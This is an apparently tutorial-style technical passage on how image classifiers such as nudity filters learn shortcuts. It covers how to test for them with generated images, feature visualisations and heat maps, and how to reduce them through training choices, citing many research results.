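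Bird feeders, DVDs and white space on documents were much weaker or missing in generated pictures, while palm trees and wood textures were too strong. Rare concepts tended to have the largest errors. Overuse also appears in another study, by Wiles and colleagues. In a count of 100 of their generated crayfish pictures, 9% were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 crayfish in nature.

A second generator helps if it makes different concept errors from the first. The errors of two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, so switching between them would add little. The older version's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's, so either of those generators is a better choice.

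Overused concepts are harder to catch this way, because Bohacek and colleagues found no clear case specific to one generator. All four generators, for instance, drew unusually dark shadows under animals. If only the pictures with an animal have such a shadow, a classifier that relies on shadows will seem to detect animals. Adding similar shadows under other objects would reveal that it relies on shadows.

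These four generators are old, and newer ones draw many things better. But *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that recent models still skip parts of complex instructions. When asked to edit a picture, they sometimes return it unchanged or draw a new one. An unchanged picture would make a classifier wrongly appear robust to the requested edit.

### Associations hidden in the prompt

A generator may draw the right object in the right place and still change something else. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the editing model made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Any of these changes could cause a drop in accuracy after such an edit. The tester can look for them by taking the same kind of inventory as for a training set, including the subject's size, pose and condition, and comparing it across the rows of the design.

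Vendrow and colleagues describe a case where such a hidden difference nearly led to the wrong conclusion that a grass background makes plates very hard to recognise. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". But plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and the generated ones were nearly always empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass.

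To separate the two causes, the researchers taught the generator a new "word" for each ImageNet class, based on that class's training pictures. The plates it generated with the word for that class looked more like those in ImageNet. The classifier recognised 90% of them when the prompt was neutral, 75% when it placed the plate in the grass, and 6% when it asked for an empty plate.

This method is designed to reproduce the patterns in the training set, so it is useful for changing one thing at a time but would miss a shortcut if the tester forgot to vary the feature behind it. For example, a classifier that recognises plates by their food would do well on all the plates with food. The researchers also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's predictions confirmed that the missing food caused its errors.

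## Finding what excites and what suppresses the classifier

Tests on chosen images, whether photographed or generated, can miss a shortcut that the tester didn't think to vary. A tester who has the network's weights can instead compute which images raise a score and which lower it.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same calculation can give the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels, which shows how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The tester starts with noise, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. Researchers call this activation maximisation and the resulting images feature visualisations. Changing the pixels in the opposite direction lowers the score.

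### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would get high confidence from a handwritten-digit classifier or an ImageNet classifier. They mostly used an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that get the highest confidence. The method changed some images pixel by pixel and generated others from a small formula, which tends to produce regular patterns.

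After 200 generations, the digit classifier's median confidence was 99.99% for both the images evolved pixel by pixel and the patterned images, though none of them looked like digits. The ImageNet classifier's median confidence was only 22% for the pixel-by-pixel images, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. For the patterned images, its median was 88%, similar to its confidence on real photographs.

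Many of the patterned images contained some features of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything typical of it. These features were often repeated, and in many images removing some of the copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have been less confident about an image that repeated rows of buttons many times.

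Their main explanation is that discriminative training divides the whole space of possible images, while the training photographs occupy only a small part of it. An image can be deep inside the "baseball" region and still be far from any photograph of a baseball. A generative model also estimates how probable the image itself is, so it might flag such an image as strange. The generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet photographs well enough to test this.

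The patterns in these images are enough for a high score, but the network may still use the rest of a baseball in an ordinary photograph. Some of the patterns are also specific to one network. A second ImageNet classifier, which differed only in its random starting weights, gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both networks were at least 99% confident about only 6%. A pattern that recurs after retraining is more likely to come from the training data, so it is more useful for finding shortcuts.

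Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the unrecognisable images to the training set as an extra class. This did not help with digits. After 15 rounds of this, when a quarter of the training images belonged to the extra class, they could still evolve new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

With ImageNet, the median confidence for new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had bred these pictures on a website, using the same kind of drawing formula. The network had evidently learned to recognise the formula's pictures, whether or not they showed an object. As with any negative set, if all the images in the extra class come from one source, the source is the easiest thing to learn.

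### The two ends of a nudity filter

Goh (2016), in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, applied the idea to Yahoo's moderation filter, a network that scores pictures from 0 (suitable for the workplace) to 1 (unsuitable). Goh adjusted the input of an image generator instead of the pixels, a technique from a later paper by Nguyen and co-workers. The generator was trained on unrelated natural images, so its output looks more like a picture than noise.

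Random pictures from the generator resembled abstract art and got low scores. When Goh raised the score, the pictures became clearly pornographic. When Goh lowered it, they turned into pastoral scenes with hills and streams. The example classifiers from earlier predict different results for this experiment:

| Classifier | Score of abstract pictures | Content after raising the score | Content after lowering the score |
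|---|---|---|---|
| Target detector | Low | The target | Nothing in particular |
| Default detector | High | Anything without default evidence | Default images |
| Two-sided classifier | In between | The target | Default images |
| open_nsfw | Low, but above 0 | Pornography | Pastoral scenery |

The hills must have counted as evidence for "safe". If "safe" meant only the absence of nudity, an abstract picture would already have the lowest possible score, and adding hills could not lower it. Goh suspects that the hills came from the negative examples in the training set, which seems likely, since a stream and an abstract pattern are equally free of nudity.

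The result fits a two-sided classifier that leans towards the target. In the earlier family of formulas, setting the bias to −2 gives 6*t* − 2*d* − 2, where *t* is now nudity and *d* is scenery. An abstract picture gets a 12% probability of nudity, a landscape gets 2%, and a naked person in a landscape gets 88%. Goh also tried to excite the network's "unsafe" and "safe" outputs at the same time, and the unsafe output dominated in some experiments. This agrees with the 88% figure, but the dominance may depend on how much weight Goh gave each output.

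Any two-class softmax network has two output units, but only the difference between their scores affects its answer, so a tester should raise and lower that difference. Goh instead describes the two outputs as independent units, each with its own preferred content.

The evidence is still informal. Goh judged the pictures by eye, and scenery may be easier for the generator to draw than other safe subjects. A tester could check the finding by comparing the scores for pictures of the same people in front of hills and in front of a neutral background.

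Goh's method can also suggest new tests. When Goh steered the pictures towards particular scenes, the safe versions scored at most 0.05 for six of the eight scenes, but the five desert pictures scored between 0.06 and 0.9. Perhaps the filter treats sand as skin. Testing it on photographs of real deserts could confirm this.

### Evidence that isn't in the picture

A classifier can also respond to something that is missing. Stay-Positive, the method for detecting fakes, did not rule this out. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image, without changing anything else, lowers the unit's activation.

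To do this, a network needs a unit with a negative weight from a detector of the concept. The unit also needs a source of positive activation, such as a bias or a different concept, so that it is active when the first concept is missing. For example, let *s* be 1 if an image contains an Irish setter's snout and *p* be 1 if it contains a spaniel's. The unit max(0, s − p) is then 1 for an ordinary picture of a setter and drops to 0 if somebody adds a spaniel's snout.

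Heat maps usually miss evidence that comes from a feature's absence. A common method, Integrated Gradients, fades the image in from black and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way. For a simple weighted sum, the result is each feature's weight times its value. The earlier default detector computes 4 − 8*d*, where *d* is clothing. In a picture of a naked person, *d* is 0, so clothing contributes −8 × 0 = 0 and doesn't appear on the heat map, even though the lack of clothing is the whole reason for the high score. In a picture of a clothed person, *d* is 1, so the heat map shows −8 on the clothes.

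Hesse and colleagues therefore propose two changes to the usual methods:

- Non-target attribution makes the heat map for one class's score on images from other classes. For a nudity filter, this means mapping the "nudity" score on safe pictures and looking for regions with negative values.
- Visualisation by minimisation looks for the input that lowers a unit's activation the most. The tester has to measure the activation before the rectifier, which would turn all negative values into zero.

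They tried both methods on a tiny network that had learned to detect a green pixel in an image. Red and blue pixels were equally common in both classes, so they carried no information about the label, but an ordinary heat map for the "no green" output highlighted them. The non-target heat map gave the green pixel a negative value, and minimisation also identified the green pixel.

Heat maps can look sensible and still misrepresent how a network recognizes the default class. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) added a ball to every cat picture in a set of cats and dogs and trained networks on the altered set. One network scored 99% on pictures like these and 74% when the cats had no ball. On dog pictures, its heat maps mostly highlighted the dog, as did those of a network trained without balls.

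Schaaf and colleagues then replaced the highlighted regions with random pixels, one small square at a time, and measured the average drop in the prediction. With the two heat-map methods that worked best, the drop was about 0.7 for cats with balls and 0.00 for dogs. Replacing the dog's pixels didn't lower the prediction because the network used "dog" as its fallback output.

The same network design, trained without balls, showed the opposite pattern, but more weakly. The drop was 0.18 to 0.36 for dogs and at most 0.05 for cats. This suggests that "cat" was now the fallback, unless the random pixels counted as evidence for "cat". A tester should therefore follow every heat map with a test that changes the highlighted region.

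### How common encoded absence is

To look for encoded absence in ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues took each unit in a late layer and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted either a small random patch or one of the small patches that activated the unit least into a corner of each photograph. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. In a ResNet-50, the three values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

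The effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer. These counts probably overstate how much absence matters. The researchers chose the patches for their low activation, and for the first two networks the measured average included the patch itself, so some drop was almost guaranteed.

A better test is whether the patches change the network's prediction. Hesse and colleagues took photographs that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important unit for each, and pasted that unit's eight least-activating patches around the border. The prediction changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they blocked every increase in activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction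 changed for 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

Suppression alone therefore has a real but much smaller effect in this test. The figure may be too low, because the patches targeted only one unit per photograph. In the units the researchers examined more closely, the suppressing patches often came from similar classes, such as another breed of dog. This suggests that absence is most useful for telling similar classes apart. A filter with near misses in its negative set might use absence the same way.

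### A shortcut with two sides

Encoded absence also affects attempts to remove a shortcut. In a public collection of skin images, coloured patches often appear next to harmless moles. Hesse and colleagues imitated this by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. They compared ordinary training with two corrections. The first penalised the patch's influence on the "benign" score. The second also penalised its influence on the "malignant" score for the same images (a non-target attribution).

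| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant images | Malignant images with a patch labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 59% | 43% |

The reversed test showed that the network still used the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer after the first correction, even though it seemed mostly repaired on images without patches. After the second correction, it reached 81% on images without patches, the same as a network trained on images that never had any.

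The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant images without a patch but only 43% of those with one (last column), so some bias remained, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed it. The method also requires the developer to know about the shortcut and mark where it is in each image, and it roughly doubled the computation needed for training. The extra benefit was smaller in a vision transformer, where accuracy on the reversed test rose from 56% with the first correction to 60% with the second.

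### Why one class and not the other

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) directly explain an image classifier's choice between two classes. They collect the hidden features that support each class and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. They break down the features on one side into four concepts and show each concept as a set of crops from real photographs.

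They used this to compare Alaskan malamutes with Siberian huskies, two similar breeds. Explanations of each class alone showed mostly dogs' faces and looked almost the same. In the contrastive explanation, three of the four concepts for "malamute" showed grass. To test the effect of grass, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted it into the corner of 128 pictures that the network had labelled "husky". On average, the probability of "husky" fell from 16.5% to 11.7% and that of "malamute" rose from 8.0% to 10.0%. A black patch of the same size lowered both slightly, so grass did favour "malamute", although "husky" still had the higher average probability.

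They also tested whether such concepts are enough to produce a label. For each ImageNet class, they picked four crops that the network did not assign to that class and stitched them together. For 911 of the 1,000 classes, the network assigned the combined picture to the class. For example, it classified a picture showing a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, but no ball, as "basketball" with 87% confidence.

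This test depends on having many classes to take crops from. Herdt and Otero Baguer expect it to fail for a classifier with two very different classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, because pictures of aeroplanes don't contain parts that could explain "dog". A filter trained on nudes and landscapes would have the same problem. The tester could take the crops from a wider collection of images instead.

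### How far to trust a visualisation

Feature visualisations can expose a shortcut. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes images optimised for the class "llama" that contained the diamond pattern of wire fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. The results varied from run to run even with fixed random seeds, so the procedure is worth repeating several times.

Such a picture can be faked, though, so it isn't proof. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network with an added circuit that detects whether its input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress. The network classified photographs almost as well as before, with ImageNet accuracy of 68.7% instead of 69.1%, but its visualisations could show any picture the researchers chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. A company could in principle use this trick to deceive an outside auditor.

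Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how a standard network processes photographs of a class and visualisations of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the two differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore get a high score even when the network processes it differently from photographs.

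They also proved that even the images with the highest and lowest possible scores, and the scores themselves, are not enough to predict how a network will score a new image. Without further assumptions, they don't even determine whether its score will be closer to the highest or the lowest. The proof shows that visualisations can't guarantee correct predictions, but it doesn't imply that they usually mislead, and the experiment tested only one visualisation method on an old network. Still, their advice to explore with visualisations and confirm with other methods is sensible.

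More natural-looking pictures are not necessarily more faithful. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the rules researchers add to keep images natural may introduce biases of their own. *VITAL* (2025) instead matches the features of the generated image to those of real reference images, and needs only about 50 references per class. But if all the references show llamas behind fences, a fence in the generated image could come from the references rather than from anything the network relies on.

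### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The hardest case is a shortcut that the tester isn't looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with a planted cue in one class. The cue was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into that class.

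Heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the test image contained them, but they didn't reliably reveal the blur. They also often highlighted the tag for networks that didn't use it. When the images had no tag, the heat maps didn't clearly show that the network relied on one.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who knew nothing about the cues gave faulty networks a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. So the explanations may have raised some doubts but didn't lead people to reject the networks. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew which cues to look for and saw scores measuring the network's dependence on them.

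*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite one such case, in which researchers used heat maps to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. A tool called SpRAy automates such searches by grouping similar heat maps, but Delzer and Bender report that it works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images lack the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that heat maps can fail to show a network's sensitivity to geometric changes.

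In another success, Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* traced a unit's activation back to the pixels and showed that an early version of the company's nudity filter treated red lips and navels as signs of nudity. Clarifai blamed a shortage of both in the "safe" training pictures, and noted that its test set of 428,271 images had the same gap and so would never have revealed the problem.

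Luck may partly explain the difference from the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. Clarifai happened to examine photographs in which lips and navels were visible, and a heat map can't highlight a cue that isn't in the picture. Testers who don't know what they are looking for should therefore examine many varied pictures from both classes, then test each suspected cue directly, for instance by scoring the same portraits with and without red lipstick.

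## Training choices that favour learning the target

The right fix depends on the test results. A default detector needs different negative examples, because its training images made the default class easier to recognise than the target. A classifier that uses a shortcut, such as bedrooms or red lips, to recognise the target needs images that contain the shortcut or the target but not both. A developer can also change the training method, but this usually takes more work, and the evidence that it helps is mixed.

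### More varied and harder negatives

Widening the negative set is the obvious first step to avoid training a default detector. In the worked example, training on landscapes labelled "safe" made a nudity filter more like the target detector.

When a classifier is trained with extra images from outside its classes, the variety of those images matters more than their number. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, then tested how well it could detect kinds of image it had never seen. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking, was 78.5% with extra images from ten classes of another collection, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Using more of that collection's 50,000 images barely helped. A varied web collection gave 90.5%, and 50,000 of its images worked almost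 as well as the whole collection.

Extra negatives also make the default label more common, which shifts scores towards "default". The developer may therefore need to lower the threshold for blocking.

Most random negatives soon contribute little to training. The gradient that lowers the target score on a negative image equals the probability the classifier gave that the image shows the target. A landscape given a 98% probability therefore has about 55 times the effect of one given 1.8%. Hard-negative mining therefore adds negatives that the classifier scores highly. The developer runs the current classifier on a large pool of images, adds the highest-scoring ones without the target to the negatives, and retrains, usually repeating the process several times.

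When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest cases but got slightly worse on images such as noise. Hard negatives should therefore supplement the varied ones, not replace them. People also have to check every mined picture, because real nudes that were left unlabelled will be at the top of the list, and training on them as "safe" would undo the improvement.

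### An "other" class and outlier exposure

Sometimes none of a classifier's labels fit an image. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden describes a plant-disease app that classified a computer keyboard as a damaged crop. An "other" class would give the app a better label for the keyboard, but Warden points out that nobody knows which of the countless possible objects to put in that class, or how many of each. If the class includes objects that look very similar to the target, the classifier can also mislabel real targets as "other".

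An "other" class constrains the learned target only for the kinds of image it contains. Suppose every nude in the training set has both a naked body, *t*, and a large skin-coloured surface, *u*, while the "other" images are green hills with neither. The scores 8t − 4 and 8u − 4 fit these images equally well. The first gives a desert with skin-coloured sand a 2% probability of nudity and the second gives it 98%, and adding a million more green hills would not change that. The "other" class can separate the two scores only if it includes images with *u* but without *t*. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, argue that a finite sample cannot capture the full variety of an "other" class, and that the problem gets worse as images get larger.

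Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, uses the extra images differently. It trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all the ordinary classes:

loss = cross-entropy on labelled images + λ × cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's output on outliers.

They set λ to 0.5 for images, which hardly affected ordinary accuracy, and flagged any image on which the network had low confidence. At a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images, the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a scene classifier, the share fell from 63.5% to 28.2%. The foreign test images came from different collections than the outliers used in training, so the networks had learned more than how to recognise one source.

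The choice of outliers also matters. Networks exposed to photographs distorted with noise quickly memorised the noise and did no better on new kinds of image. Outlier exposure also helped networks with an explicit "other" class, but using that class worked less well than relying on low confidence across the ordinary classes.

Outlier exposure is a poor choice for a filter whose default label fits the extra images. A landscape is safe, so the developer should label it "safe". In the worked example, a picture with neither kind of evidence has a score of *c*. Outlier exposure trains for equal probabilities, which moves *c* towards 0 and produces a two-sided classifier, whereas the label "safe" moves *c* towards −4 and produces a target detector.

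For the plant app, Warden suggests first running a separate classifier to check whether the picture contains leaves, and stopping with an error message if it doesn't. This classifier also has its own negative examples, but detecting leaves is much easier than diagnosing a disease.

### Pairs that differ only in the target

Suppose the classifier relies on bedrooms. The most direct remedy is a pair of pictures of the same bedroom, one with a naked person, labelled "nudity", and one without, labelled "safe". Any weight on the bedroom raises the nudity score of both pictures by the same amount, which helps with the first and hurts with the second. The developer should make such pairs in several settings, because if they all show bedrooms, the bias term can offset the bedroom's weight, and training may then do little to remove that weight.

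The best evidence for training on matched pairs is that the AI-image detectors trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies identified more fakes than a detector trained on unmatched images.

A developer can also pair images that have the same label and differ only in the shortcut. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) presents a generator that adds or removes a shortcut in medical images, mainly to detect shortcut learning, and proposes adding the generated images to the training set. The main risk is that an edit also changes the signs of disease, which would make the label wrong. Editing can also leave traces, which become a new shortcut if the developer edits only the images without the target, so both images in a pair should go through the same editor.

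A single pair of images is too few for ordinary training. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) paired a picture of a van on a road with a copy in which snow replaced the road. Further training on this example did not help an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles in snow. Directly editing one layer's weights, so that snow features produced the same output as road features, did help, including with vehicles other than vans. The edit reduced accuracy on 246 ordinary test images containing snow only from 92.3% to 91.1%.

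They also tried to repair a CLIP model that labelled household objects "iPod" when they had a note with that word on them. The weight edit fixed all the errors, but the test used only six photographs. Further training fixed many of the errors but sometimes introduced a new shortcut, in which the model associated the word "iPod" with the object in the training example.

### More weight for rare combinations

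Many training sets contain a few images on which the shortcut fails. In Waterbirds, the four combinations of bird and background have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. The developer can give the four groups equal influence by weighting each image from the smallest group 62 times as heavily as one from the largest, or by keeping only 56 images from each group, which leaves 224. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights throughout training so that the groups with the highest loss count most.

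Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared these methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the images show blond men. "Worst" is accuracy on the worst group, and "mean" is accuracy with the groups as common as in training:

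| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Equal-sized groups | Training and validation | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
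| Retraining the last layer | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Every method with both figures available raised the worst result and lowered the mean. The drop in the mean is expected, because a shortcut helps on images that resemble the training set. The methods also require someone to label the shortcut as well as the class. Reweighting for one shortcut can also strengthen another, as the UrbanCars experiments showed.

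### Retraining only the last layer

The repair in the last row of the table takes the least computation. The developer trains a network as usual, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small set in which every combination is equally common. The other layers stay fixed. A penalty on the size of the new layer's weights favours solutions that use few features. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor for an ImageNet-sized collection.

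This works only if the network has already learned the target. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it often has. One network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird scored only 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%. The network had learned the birds' features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped it learn them.

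The method did not work well on images of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 above it when the digit matched the vehicle in every training image. The network's features then contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to use. When even 1% of the training images were mismatched, the features contained enough. A few counterexamples in the original training set may therefore help more than a better last layer.

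Results are less convincing on the skin images with coloured patches, which appear only beside benign moles. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, created the missing combination by pasting patches onto malignant images:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
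| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

On images without a patch, the retrained classifier caught more cancers than the original but also raised more false alarms. Much of this could come from the change in label frequency. The original training set had 7.5 benign images for each malignant one, while the retraining set had equal numbers, and that difference alone should move the scores by about 2 towards "malignant".

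The last row also looks suspicious, because pasted patches had almost no effect on the original network but seem to have made "malignant" more likely after retraining. The new layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. Testing with real patches beside malignant moles would show whether it did.

Le and colleagues found another limit when they examined individual units. Some units that the new layer relied on responded to the mole when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer can give such a unit more or less weight, but it can't separate the unit's response to the mole from its response to the patch.

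### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Just Train Twice looks for the rare combinations automatically. It trains one network, then gives the images with a high loss more weight when training a second network, on the assumption that these images break the shortcut. But its figures in the table depend on a validation set with group labels, which the researchers used to choose settings such as when to stop training the first network. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field need such labels, at least for tuning.

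Li and colleagues, in their paper on generative classifiers, compared methods without any group labels. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice then scored 32.9% on the worst group, against 32.2% for ordinary training. Balancing the two classes scored 31.6%. On CelebA, balancing the classes did help, from 50.5% to 68.9%, probably because blond hair is rare there overall. (On Waterbirds, ordinary training does much worse here than in the table, probably because these networks had no earlier training on ImageNet.)

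Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, try to isolate an unlabelled shortcut inside the network. Their model compresses each image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list, but its classifier receives only a small part of the list. The shortcut tends to end up in that part because it predicts the label and takes little space. A second classifier then trains on the rest. In a test where most pictures of blond people had a blue square, images rebuilt from the small part always had the square but showed different faces. Images rebuilt from the rest resembled the original face and only sometimes had the square.

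The method relies on the shortcut being easier to encode than the target. If the target is easier, the model could remove the target instead. A developer therefore still needs to know what the shortcut is, or at least have some test images in which it doesn't predict the target. It is usually safer to find the shortcut with the earlier tests and label a small set of images. The balanced set for the skin images, for example, had only 240 pictures, 60 of each combination.

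### Separate outputs and one-class models

Softmax makes the classes compete. One alternative is to give each class its own yes-or-no output, so that the probability for class *k* is 1 / (1 + exp(−sₖ)), where sₖ is that class's score. A picture of a car park can then get a low probability for both "cat" and "dog".

Giving each class a separate output doesn't ensure that the network learns the target concept. If every training image shows either a nude or a clothed person, the "nudity" output can still compute 4 − 8*d*, where *d* indicates clothing, so that it is positive whenever clothes are missing. On CIFAR-10, a network with separate outputs distinguished ordinary from foreign images with an average AUC of 88.8%, compared with 89.3% for softmax. Outlier exposure, which adds extra images to training, raised these figures to 97.1% and 97.8%, a much larger difference than that between the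 two forms of output. Separate outputs are still sensible when a picture can belong to several classes.

A one-class model trains only on target images, so it can't become a default detector. It accepts a new image if the image is close to the training images, if the model can reconstruct it accurately, or if the model assigns it a high probability. It can still learn a shortcut, because if all the nudes in the training set are in bedrooms, the model learns bedrooms as part of the target.

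One-class models also often fail to separate their class from other images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to estimate how probable an image is, using only CIFAR-10 photographs. It usually rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than new CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Outlier exposure raised the AUC to 75.8%, but the model was then no longer learning from one class alone. The one-class detector of AI-generated images had similar trouble, because many fakes lay very close to real photographs.

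### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and then compares the classes. For an image *x*, it picks the label *y* with the largest value of

p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(x | y) is the probability of the image given the label and p(y) is how common the label is.

Li and colleagues used diffusion models. To classify a bird, their system adds random noise to the picture and has the network remove it twice, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". After repeating this with 100 samples of noise, it chooses the label that gave the smaller error. They tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA, microscope images from a new hospital (Camelyon) and satellite images from later years (FMoW), without using group labels. The figures are for the worst group, the new hospital, or the worst region in the later years:

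| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best other method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The proposed explanation is that an ordinary classifier has little left to learn once it can use a shortcut to answer correctly and confidently. A generative classifier must model the whole image, so it has to learn both the bird and the water. In a test on online comments, the gradients from the common examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one. Larger ordinary networks didn't close the gap.

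The generative method's advantage varies a lot. On CelebA, balancing the classes did almost as well and was more accurate overall (94.1% against 91.2%). In a simplified model with artificial data, the generative method did better than the ordinary one when the true feature matched the label very consistently, and worse when that feature was noisier. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

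The method also requires a lot of computation. The paper's image model had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, and took about three days to train on one graphics processor. Classifying one picture takes 200 passes through the network instead of one, which the paper calls impractical at present.

A generative classifier still compares classes. Suppose it gives a landscape a log-probability of −9,005 under "clothed" and −9,000 under "nude". If the classes are equally common, the difference of 5 becomes a 99.3% probability of nudity, no matter how badly the image fits both labels. Li and colleagues note that one of their models reached 90% accuracy even though the pictures it generated had obvious flaws. The developer could reject images that are improbable under both labels, but that check can be unreliable, as the house numbers show.

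Other results support parts of the case. *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero et al., 2025) reports that diffusion classifiers are competitive with standard ones on chest X-rays and skin images, though competitive accuracy doesn't show that a classifier avoids shortcuts. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that three large image generators, used as classifiers, classified images by shape rather than texture 92 to 99% of the time when the two conflicted, much as people do. But *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that ImageNet networks with a stronger preference for shape did worse on ordinary test images, and that this preference did not reliably predict robustness.

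Yang and colleagues had earlier concluded that generative models alone don't prevent shortcut learning, but they studied a hybrid that learns to rebuild images and still chooses the label with an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues found much the same for text, where learning to predict the comments as well as the labels didn't help. The advantage seems to require giving each class its own model and comparing those models to choose the label.

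In the most direct challenge, *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared a generative network with an ordinary one of nearly equal size on artificial data. The generative network relied more on the shortcut, and its performance got much worse as they added irrelevant inputs. They argue that a shortcut common in a class becomes part of the model's description of that class, so the model gives low probability to examples without it. They also object that the artificial test by Li and colleagues favoured the generative method because it could calculate its solution directly, while the ordinary method had to approximate its solution step by step.

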